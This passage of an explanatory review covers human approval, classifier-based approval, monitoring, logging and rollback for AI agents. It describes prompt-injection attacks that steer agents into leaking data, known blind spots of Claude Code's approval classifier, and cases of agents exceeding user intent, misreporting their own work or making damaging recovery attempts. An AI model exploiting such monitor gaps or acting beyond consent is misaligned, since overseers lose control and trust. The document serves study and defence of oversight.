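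Fixed lists also become less effective as users add exceptions. Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could add rules to approve some commands in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which allows almost anything because the agent can write the program itself.

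AWS's three tiers are based more directly on an action's consequences. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises customers to let agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, to notify an operator as medium-risk actions proceed, and to require approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. It recommends encoding the tiers as policies at the gateway between the agent and its tools. The policies then apply even if the agent fails to ask for approval or an attacker persuades it not to.

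The middle tier, in which the agent acts and then sends a notice, follows from the same arithmetic as the others. A notice can save only the recoverable part of the loss, $R$, but it is less disruptive than a question. Suppose a wrong change to a delivery address costs $80, of which the shop can recover $70 if it notices the same day. With a 1% error rate and the same 60% chance of noticing, a notice saves 42 cents. Asking beforehand would save only six cents more, which isn't worth an interruption. If the agent deletes a database that nobody backed up, $R$ is zero and a notice saves nothing.

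AWS's own documents differ somewhat on which actions need approval. Its security guidance for human approval lets read-only actions proceed but requires one reviewer for low-risk writes, meaning minor changes to data. Under AWS's three tiers, a low-risk write that someone can reverse needs neither approval nor a notice. An agent correcting the spelling of a customer's street would therefore have to wait for a reviewer under the security guidance but not under the tiers. Neither rule is unreasonable, but a company that uses both documents has to choose which rule to apply to these changes.

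A money threshold is easier to apply because the software only has to read a number. Rearranging the basic rule gives $c/(p \times d)$ as the amount above which the agent should ask, which is $167 for an error rate of 1%. But if the agent pays a new recipient wrongly 5% of the time and a regular supplier 0.1% of the time, the thresholds should be $33 and $1,667. With a single limit, the agent asks too often about the supplier and too rarely about new recipients. The amount may also have little to do with the loss. The agent could spend $12 renewing the wrong web address while the right one expires and the shop goes offline. And, as with the small refunds, a $600 payment stays below the limit if the supplier sends four invoices for $150.

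### Approval that relaxes with experience

The Singapore Consensus would let developers relax approval once an agent has proved reliable, but higher stakes require a longer record. After $n$ actions with no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about $3/n$, by a common statistical rule of thumb. For refunds of $400, asking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below one in 240, which takes about 720 refunds without an error to show. For the $200,000 deletion, it would take 360,000 deletions without an error.

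The record also understates the agent's error rate if it consists of the owner's approvals. She misses 40% of errors, so an agent that errs in 1% of cases appears to err in 0.6%. Customer complaints will reveal some of the missed errors later, but this improves the record only if someone then corrects it. A record describes a particular combination of model, tools and task, so if the provider replaces the model, the owner has much less reason to rely on the 720 refunds.

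AWS calls a lasting permission a "persistent trust grant" and points out that the reviewer judges future actions when giving the grant, instead of judging each one as it comes up. A single grant can cover hundreds of actions. AWS advises customers to limit each grant to a specific command, resource or pattern of arguments, and to make it revocable. High-risk actions should need fresh confirmation at intervals or not qualify at all. Nobody should approve all future actions of a given type without limits on their arguments.

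A permission for "refunds of up to $50 to the card that paid for the order" would meet these conditions, but one for just "refunds" would not. AWS's coding tool Kiro offers much coarser control than the advice calls for. AWS describes a supervised mode, in which someone reviews each action before it takes effect, and an autopilot mode with full autonomy for trusted workflows. A user who switches to autopilot after watching the tool edit files well for a month also stops reviewing deletions, unless some other control covers them.

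### When a model does the approving

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, Anthropic has replaced most questions to the user with a second model, the classifier, which decides whether each risky action may go ahead. The user hears about it only if something goes wrong. As of November 2026, Anthropic documents auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, replacing manual approval.

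In Anthropic's March 2026 design, read-only tools ran without going through the classifier. So did file edits inside the project, because developers can review and undo them with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions went to the classifier, which worked in two stages. The first stage gave a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second stage reasoned through the action only if the first had blocked it. Among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and both stages together blocked 0.4%.

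The second stage lets more dangerous actions through in exchange. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With both stages, it missed 17% of them, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17% figure is more relevant to a well-meaning agent, but with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

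In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the consent. For example, it could take a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user had not mentioned. Anthropic has since published strict rules in its November documentation. The user must name the branch before the agent may overwrite its history, so "you can force-push" is not enough. Approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, but the classifier can lose it when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

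AWS argues that fixed logic should make the final decision instead of a model, because an attacker could plant text that persuades a model to rate a dangerous action as safe. Anthropic tries to prevent the same attack by limiting what the classifier reads. The software passes on the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes web pages, file contents and the agent's own explanations. This makes the classifier harder to manipulate but gives it less information. If the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic's auto mode also enforces a user's fixed prohibitions, so the two companies differ over the many actions for which nobody has written a rule.

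Anthropic published more tests in August 2026, most of which it had run or paid for. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier and shared some of its successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so it hadn't simply patched the known ones.

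Another of the August results is weaker evidence than it looks. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had commissioned, ran 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But the same models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks on average with the approval checks switched off, so fewer than one success in 720 was to be expected anyway. The clearer evidence for model-based approval in that test comes from a competitor. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% when a model reviewed the actions. (OpenAI has released a new version of that reviewer since the test.)

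*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of auto mode, found far more misses than Anthropic had reported, partly because file edits bypassed the classifier. In its tasks, the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Machine Heart's summary of the test, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports a miss rate of 81% across 128 scenarios. That figure is second-hand and the scenarios were ambiguous by design, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The test does show a weakness in treating edits as harmless because someone can undo them. An edit to a settings file can change a live system as soon as another program reads the file, and restoring the file won't undo what that program did.

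### Running the command before deciding

A person or model that sees only the wording of a command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard command that clears out temporary files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, whose build file contains different instructions, the same command deletes the source code and its history.

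The Caper system runs an agent's command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, cuts off the network, runs the command and records what happens. A program condenses the record into a short report of the files that changed, the passwords or keys that the command read and the connections it attempted. A model then compares the report with what the user asked for. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why, so the agent can look for another way. In one recorded case, Caper blocked a script presented as a dependency check after it read a file of credentials and tried to contact an outside server.

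Wu and colleagues tested this on 682 coding tasks in which doing the obvious thing would cause harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, one of which was auto mode with a different company's model as its classifier. In 102 further tasks, they hid the harm inside the tools that the commands ran. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Each of the 102 tasks also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper wrongly blocked one of these. They ran each task only once per system, but the gap on hidden harm is too wide to be due to chance.

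Caper measures part of the formula's $L$ before anyone has to decide, but only for effects that stay inside the saved environment. It can measure the effects of deleting a customer database on the shop's own test server, but not those of an email, a refund or a bank transfer, because a trial run either stops short of the real action or carries it out. For those actions, the owner still needs a rating, a limit or a question.

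Asking the owner before the deletion is still worthwhile even with a good automatic check. Suppose auto mode's 17% miss rate applied to the shop. The classifier would cut the expected loss from a live deletion from $200 to $34. If the owner then caught 60% of the errors it missed, her review would save another $20.40 and cost $1. She may well catch that many, because she knows what she meant by "old accounts" and the classifier has to infer it. On these figures, the review is worth its cost if she catches more than about 3% of those errors. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

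## What human reviewers catch

The calculations so far assumed that the shop's owner catches 50% or 60% of errors. Those figures were invented, and the value of asking the owner depends heavily on them. In the experiments that follow, people stopped between 14% and 76% of the harmful actions they had to judge. At a 14% catch rate, asking about the $200,000 deletion saves an average of $28 of the $200 expected loss, compared with $120 at 60%. That still justifies $1 of the owner's time, but it leaves $172 of expected loss.

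An approval step prevents harm only if the reviewer sees the facts that make an action harmful, understands them, has time to consider them, and can refuse without suffering for it. If each of these four conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the reviewer would catch only 41% of errors.

### Seeing the relevant facts

A request can look harmless because the harm lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the user sees an approved recipient and an ordinary file name.

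Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to approve or refuse, half of which broke the user's instructions. They tested four approval screens, with 20 people using each.

| Approval screen | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
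| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last screen added none, but it showed how they were connected: the attachment came from the raw rows, so sending it would pass them to the auditor. This may have helped further, though the evidence is weak. With that screen, reviewers approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests than with the log after statistical adjustment, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more.

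The better screens also made people refuse more harmless requests, which matters more in a shop than in the experiment. Suppose ten of the owner's next 1,000 requests are harmful and the same rates apply. With the last screen, she would approve two or three harmful actions instead of five or six. She would also refuse about 140 harmless requests instead of 82, and take nearly five hours longer. Her real results would probably be worse, because people who rarely see a harmful request get used to approving, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge.

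A statement of consequences also has to be correct. The volunteers saw only correct statements, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would produce them, it failed to flag 13 of 120 violations. They have not yet tested whether people notice a wrong statement. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either the log or the consequence screen.

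### Understanding them

Reviewers can miss an error even when they have all the facts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web and shows each of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The employees and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, an employee believed an entry in the agent's log that three items had been added to a food order, although the browser showed only two.

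The researchers then designed a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on how often they correctly judged whether the answer was right. When people missed an error, those using the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those using the old one. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's procedure had seemed reasonable. A study this small could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

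*Automation bias* is accepting an automated system's output without enough checking. It can affect the first request of the day as much as the hundredth, so rest alone won't prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with *anchoring*, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Approval steps almost always show people the agent's proposed action first.

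*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulated environment. The researchers examined what happened when users took part in the planning and in the execution.

Users who took part could repair imperfect plans and correct mistakes during execution, which improved the results. But taking part did not help them judge when to trust the agent. He and colleagues suggest that users trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans looked plausible. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and lowered users' confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks it made the plans worse. So if the shop's owner can edit her agent's plan, as IMDA recommends, she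 can introduce errors as well as remove them.

Watching an agent work has mixed effects too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on web pages containing "dark patterns", designs that manipulate visitors into choices against their interests. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser, often missing actions because the screen changed quickly.

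### Having time

Reviewers also become less careful as requests accumulate, a pattern called *approval fatigue*. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, they saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Approving it had no effect, because only the wording of the request had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% refused after 50 or more requests.

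Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They were working on a project that wasn't theirs and may have felt that nothing was at stake. Nobody had told them that the study was about approvals, whereas Hossain's volunteers knew that judging requests was their job, and they refused 45% of forbidden requests even with the shortest description. The shop's owner is somewhere in between. She cares about her database, but she is usually busy with something else when the agent asks. (Anthropic published the study to support making its own classifier the default, so an independent repetition would be valuable.)

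Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what such a decline would do to safety. In the model, software gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's catch rate after $\ell$ requests is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of requests she can handle before she tires. If $C$ is 25, she catches everything in the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request until she reaches 20% at the 65th.

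Suppose the shop's agent takes 100 actions in a day, ten of them harmful, and the software ranks all 100 by risk fairly well. If the harmful actions arrive at random times among those she reviews, Turan's formula gives these results.

| Riskiest actions reviewed | Harmful actions among them | Average catch rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 100% | 7.0 |
| 50 | 9 | 87% | 7.8 |
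| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

The reviewer prevents more harm when she sees 50 requests instead of 25, because she sees two more harmful actions and her catch rate drops only slightly. She prevents less harm at 100 requests than at 50, because she sees only one more harmful action and becomes much worse at catching the other nine.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions of a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the software sent the reviewer 64% of all actions. At that setting, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer had to check everything. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%.

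This result comes from a model and involved no human reviewers. Turan states that the rise and fall follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. If they didn't, reviewing everything would stop the most harm. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error at first, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 17% at their best. The model explains how extra requests could make an agent less safe, but the owner can't use it to decide whether her own limit is 20 requests a day or 200.

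### What approval rates can show

In everyday use, people approve almost every permission request an agent makes. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August it reported 97%. It takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

An acceptance rate can't establish whether reviewers catch harmful actions. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful, and each accepts 97%. One refuses exactly the 30 harmful requests, while the other refuses 30 at random and stops about one harmful action.

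To tell them apart, Anthropic would need an independent judgement of which requests deserved refusal, and separate acceptance rates for harmful and harmless requests. It would also help to know whether users opened the details of a request and how often they later undid something they had approved. Approval time is harder to interpret, since someone who approves a familiar command in one second may still have read it. The most direct evidence would come from showing users a few dangerous requests at random during their own work, without running them.

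Anthropic has published two other comparisons, but both are inconclusive. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but they may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the rate is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command. Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval didn't prevent every serious mistake, but the difference between the modes may have causes other than the mode itself, because users chose their mode and the flagged sessions weren't a random sample.

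Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

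Most of the interruptions weren't about safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by Claude being slow or doing too much, at 17%. Stopping something dangerous isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists. So a higher interruption rate shows that people were paying attention, but not that they would have caught a harmful action in time.

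The same study examined 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents that run on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If the 0.8% figure is right, an agent that asked a human only about irreversible actions would ask about once every 125 calls.

The 0.8% figure depends heavily on what the agents were doing. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and by that standard the shop's 80 replies alone would make a fifth of its 391 daily actions irreversible. The ratings came from Claude, which judged one call at a time with little knowledge of the system around it. Reversibility is hard to judge even with more context, as the disagreements among Zhang's annotators showed.

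The two percentages also don't show whether people were involved in the irreversible calls, which could all be among the 27% that had nobody in the loop. People took some part in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

### Being free to refuse

Suppose the shop's owner hires an assistant to answer the agent's requests and expects him to handle 100 an hour. The assistant can approve a refund with one click. If he refuses, he has to explain why and deal with the customer himself. He may see that a refund looks wrong and approve it anyway.

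Firms have good reason to apply this kind of pressure. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The figure is second-hand and covers one kind of work, but where it holds, halving the time per review would cut those costs by more than a third.

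In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. People said that how closely they checked a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and time pressure. What they actually do may differ, for example at the end of a long day.

Salerno recommends that tools let a user reject a single action without rejecting the agent's whole approach, so that a refusal need not stop the work. Tools also shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because a tired user may have approved without meaning to set a rule. For example, if a user approves 20 refunds before lunch, the agent shouldn't conclude that it can stop asking about refunds.

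The experiments provide little evidence of how much such pressure matters, because Hossain's volunteers answered anonymously and had nothing to lose by refusing. An employee with a target to meet would probably refuse less often.

### How oversight can excuse a flawed system

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so she is less prepared to step in when she is needed. If the shop's agent handles every refund for a year, the owner may no longer recognise an unusual one.

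They add that overseeing an agent is harder than it appears. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging each step, foreseeing its effects and keeping track of a plan that may change, all from a stream of text that the agent produces faster than she can read. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Poor oversight could also reinforce itself. Developers train models on human feedback, and if that feedback includes careless approvals, the next model may learn that the approved actions were acceptable.

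This position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them about chatbots or older automation, so its evidence that long use of agents weakens the ability to oversee them is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues want to keep people in the process. They ask developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help users recover their understanding of the task. They also say that firms using agents should rotate reviewers, keep their skills in practice and train staff to recognise fatigue.

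Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight can then legitimise a flawed algorithm, because it reassures the public and lets the agency and the vendor avoid fixing the algorithm or justifying its use. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, before adopting it.

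Green was writing about government decisions, but the same thing could happen in the shop. A vendor might reassure the owner that a person approves every deletion. Even if she catches only 14% of the errors, the approval step saves more than it costs, so she should insist on it. But it isn't a reason to buy the agent. If the remaining expected loss of $172 per deletion is unacceptable, she needs an agent that can't delete the database or a backup that makes the deletion harmless. Green's argument applies mainly to whether to deploy the agent, which is a separate decision from how often it should ask for approval.

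### Whether fewer requests would help

People may review badly because agents ask them too much and tell them too little. If the agent asked only about consequential actions and explained them properly, the reviewer could give each one her full attention. The decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the idea that agents ask too much, and Hossain's experiment supports the idea that they explain too little. Neither study reduced the number of requests to see whether people caught more.

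*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or announcing in public that the user was travelling. One group had to approve every action. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participant for approval, including all seven that went too far. A third group first wrote rules to allow, forbid or require approval for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

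| Who decided what needed approval | Requests per person | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed it | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Removing eight harmless requests didn't make people better at spotting the seven unwanted actions. The second group blocked slightly fewer than the first, though the difference could be due to chance. The simulation was probably too short to settle the question. People who approved everything finished in less than two and a half minutes, and Anthropic's largest decline came after 50 requests. Some of the unwanted actions were also mild enough that a reasonable person might welcome them, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which most participants in every group allowed.

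Surprisingly, the third group, who had written their own rules, blocked the fewest unwanted actions. This was mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. Before the simulated day, participants had also said how they wanted the assistant to handle particular examples. In 56 cases, someone in this group had to decide on an unwanted action to which they had earlier said "never", and in 24 of those cases they approved it. The group still felt as much in control as the other groups did.

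Yan can't explain why this group approved more. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test that. Some participants also joined after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. A rule that makes the agent ask first protects the owner only if she then answers well. If she already knows the agent should never read her private messages, she should forbid it rather than have the agent ask.

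Asking less often could also have a drawback that wouldn't show up in a short experiment. If the owner sees only two requests a month, she avoids fatigue but gets little practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described. She might do better to handle a few ordinary refunds herself each week so she still knows what they look like.

None of these experiments combined fewer requests with better information over a period long enough for people to tire or lose practice. A suitable trial would randomly assign reviewers to 20 or 200 requests a day for several weeks, with the same few harmful requests in both groups. Half of each group would see a bare description of each action, and the other half would see a statement of its consequences. The researchers would need to count both the harmful actions that reviewers stopped and the harmless ones they refused.

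## Logging, monitoring and undoing actions

Even a careful reviewer will approve some harmful actions, and most schemes let an agent take many other actions without asking. The shop's owner can still limit the damage while the agent keeps working by recording what it does, having software watch for signs of trouble, and setting up its tools so that mistakes are easy to undo. IMDA calls this kind of arrangement "agent operates, human observes", in which the agent needs no approval but someone may audit its actions later.

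### What a record needs

Suppose the owner asks the agent to delete accounts that nobody has used for two years, but the agent deletes accounts *created* more than two years ago, including those of many regular customers. The owner couldn't tell what went wrong from a log entry reading "640 accounts deleted" and would need a fuller record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Clear out accounts unused for two years", from the owner at 9:02 |
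| Proposed action | Delete customer accounts |
| Arguments | Created more than two years ago |
| Rating | High |
| Approver | The owner at 9:05, "old accounts, as requested" |
| Result | 640 accounts deleted, snapshot 118 saved beforehand |

She can see the mistake only by comparing the instruction with the arguments, so the record needs both. AWS also advises customers to log who made each approval decision, when and why. The recorded result should come from the database, not the agent, because an agent can be wrong about its own work, as Replit's was.

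*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes adding an identifier for each action. A customer whose account an agent deleted could quote the identifier to challenge the deletion, without having to see the owner's instructions to the agent.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) earlier proposed activity logs as one of three ways to see what agents are doing. Another is an identifier attached to an agent's requests, so that a bank, for example, can tell that an agent is making a payment and whose agent it is. The third is real-time monitoring, in which software checks actions as they happen and can block them. The paper presents all three as options that need more research, and suggests collecting more information where the activity is riskier. With the shop's three tiers, that could look like this:

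| Tier | What the shop records | How long it keeps the record | When someone checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Action, arguments, rating and result | 30 days, then only totals | A weekly sample |
| Medium | Also the instruction and the previous value | One year | The same day |
| High | Also the approver, the reasons and a link to the snapshot | Several years | Within an hour |

(The periods are invented, and the law may require longer ones, for instance through the EU AI Act's logging duties.)

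How quickly someone checks an action should also depend on how long the shop has to undo it. A wrong delivery address is only a medium-tier mistake, but someone has to spot it before the parcel leaves at five o'clock. Totals for low-tier actions are worth keeping because they can reveal a long run of small mistaken refunds.

### Privacy and cost

Detailed logs create a privacy risk. The shop's agent reads complaints, addresses and sometimes remarks about a customer's health, and a full log would keep all of it. Chan and colleagues point out that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about the agents becomes information about the people. A company that runs agents for thousands of users is a convenient source of this information for a government, and the company could also misuse it.

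Their main reply is to collect only the data that the risk justifies and to restrict who can see it. An auditor could get totals first, then records without names, and identifiable records only with a compelling reason. Users could also place the data with a trust that controls access on their behalf.

Another reply is that real-time monitoring can work without stored logs. Software can check an email for card numbers before it goes out and keep no copy. But the shop then could not investigate a mistake discovered a month later. The software would also miss the stranger's two-step takeover of an account unless it remembered the first request.

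Detecting some harms requires long records. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates, where bias may become apparent only after many decisions. Leaving names out of the records would reduce the privacy risk but not eliminate it, since a detailed work history can identify someone.

Storing a short record of every action costs the shop very little, but reading all the records could take the owner as long as approving every action. The owner therefore needs a way to select the records that deserve attention, which in practice will usually be software.

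### Monitoring scaled to the stakes

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published by Partnership on AI in September 2025, proposes how much real-time failure detection an agent needs. The term means automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a person. The paper's contributors come from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft.

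The need for monitoring rises with the stakes, the difficulty of reversing the agent's actions, and the agent's affordances. The stakes are high if the agent handles sensitive data or affects someone's health, and low if it schedules meetings. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as remember earlier sessions or choose and combine tools as it goes. Partnership on AI recommends checks before actions, during them and across steps, because no single check catches everything.

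Affordances differ from the other two factors because they mainly affect how likely a failure is and how hard it is to spot. An agent that combines tools freely may fail in ways that nobody anticipated. Srikumar, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, gives this as the reason for monitoring: restrictions only cover failures that someone has predicted. (She is also the report's first-named author.)

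Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, sending messages and deleting data as irreversible. This is a sensible starting point for an unfamiliar tool, but an owner with a good backup can restore deleted data.

Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost as much as running the agent. A badly adjusted monitor can also overwhelm people with alerts. Having a second model judge every step costs more than the agent itself, so *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests small, cheaper monitors trained on records of healthy runs to spot unusual behaviour. They detected 71% of failures with the false-alarm rate limited to 5%.

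If the shop's agent handled 400 tasks a day and four went wrong, a monitor with those rates would catch about three. If 5% of the tasks that went well also set it off, the owner would get about 20 false alarms. Reading 23 alerts is much less work than reading 400 records, but she might still start to ignore them. She could have the monitor interrupt her only about high-tier actions and save the other alerts for the end of the day.

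### Making actions reversible

An alert is most useful when the action can still be stopped or reversed. Designers can arrange this in several ways. With *staging*, the agent prepares a change without putting it into effect, for example by leaving replies in a drafts folder. With *delayed execution*, the software holds an action for a set time and then carries it out unless someone cancels it. A *snapshot* is a copy of the data saved before the action. A *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A *compensating action*, such as refunding a mistaken charge, makes up for an earlier one.

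In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building agents around these techniques. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than code that hasn't run. Their system, GoEx, therefore lets the agent act first, and the user then keeps or undoes the result. When an action can't be undone, GoEx instead limits the agent's permissions, for example by allowing it to read email but not send it.

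For databases, GoEx offers two kinds of undo. One holds a transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it. This is reliable, but it is slower and other users may have to wait. The other asks a language model to write a reverse operation and tests it on a small mock database. Other users can keep working, but the reverse operation may be wrong. For web services, GoEx records whether each generated undo worked so that it won't rely on a bad one again. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong "at most once", but even one failure would be too many for the shop's only customer database. They report no recovery rates.

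Later work supports saving the old state rather than having a model generate an undo. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) compared the two for changes to an agent's own instructions. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original behaviour, but having a model rewrite the instructions from scratch did not. The gap was about 0.16 on a measure of how closely the behaviour returned, though the test used only three similar rewrites. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs actions and compensates for them in reverse order, so it doesn't rely on a model's reasoning.

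*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both techniques. The system takes snapshots of the agent's files and running programs. Before the agent changes a remote database, the system saves the affected rows so that it can restore them later. It refuses requests that it can't make reversible. In tests on system and database administration, the system added only 1% to 3% to completion time.

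Planarian's guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the same remote data in the meantime, which is rarely true in a shop, where new orders keep arriving. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested what happens when others do make changes. When an agent and then a person edited the same file, restoring the earlier snapshot erased the person's work. Merging the versions instead kept that work if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In another test, undoing the creation of a database table restored the database's original state exactly, but deleted a row that someone had since added.

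Few researchers have measured how often recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 of 435 works dealt with rollback and none reported its success rate. Waghmare and Sufi restored all 15 eligible files in a simulation, which shows that the method can work under favourable conditions, but the owner would learn more from restoring her own backup.

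She also shouldn't leave the repair to the agent. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied cases in which an agent's code failed after making some of its changes, and the agent then rewrote the code and carried on. It estimates that these recoveries did harm in 24.6% of cases, with a plausible range of 15.6% to 34.4%. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done. In others, the agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before it started, or ordered the wrong product. Of 51 harmful recoveries across the whole sample, 49 left the damage in place at the end.

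All of those cases came from simulated apps, and most involved older or smaller models, so current agents may do better. The problem is still a reason to use a transaction where possible, because a failure then leaves no half-finished work to repair. Trofimov and Novikov recommend exploring this but haven't tested it.

### What nobody can undo

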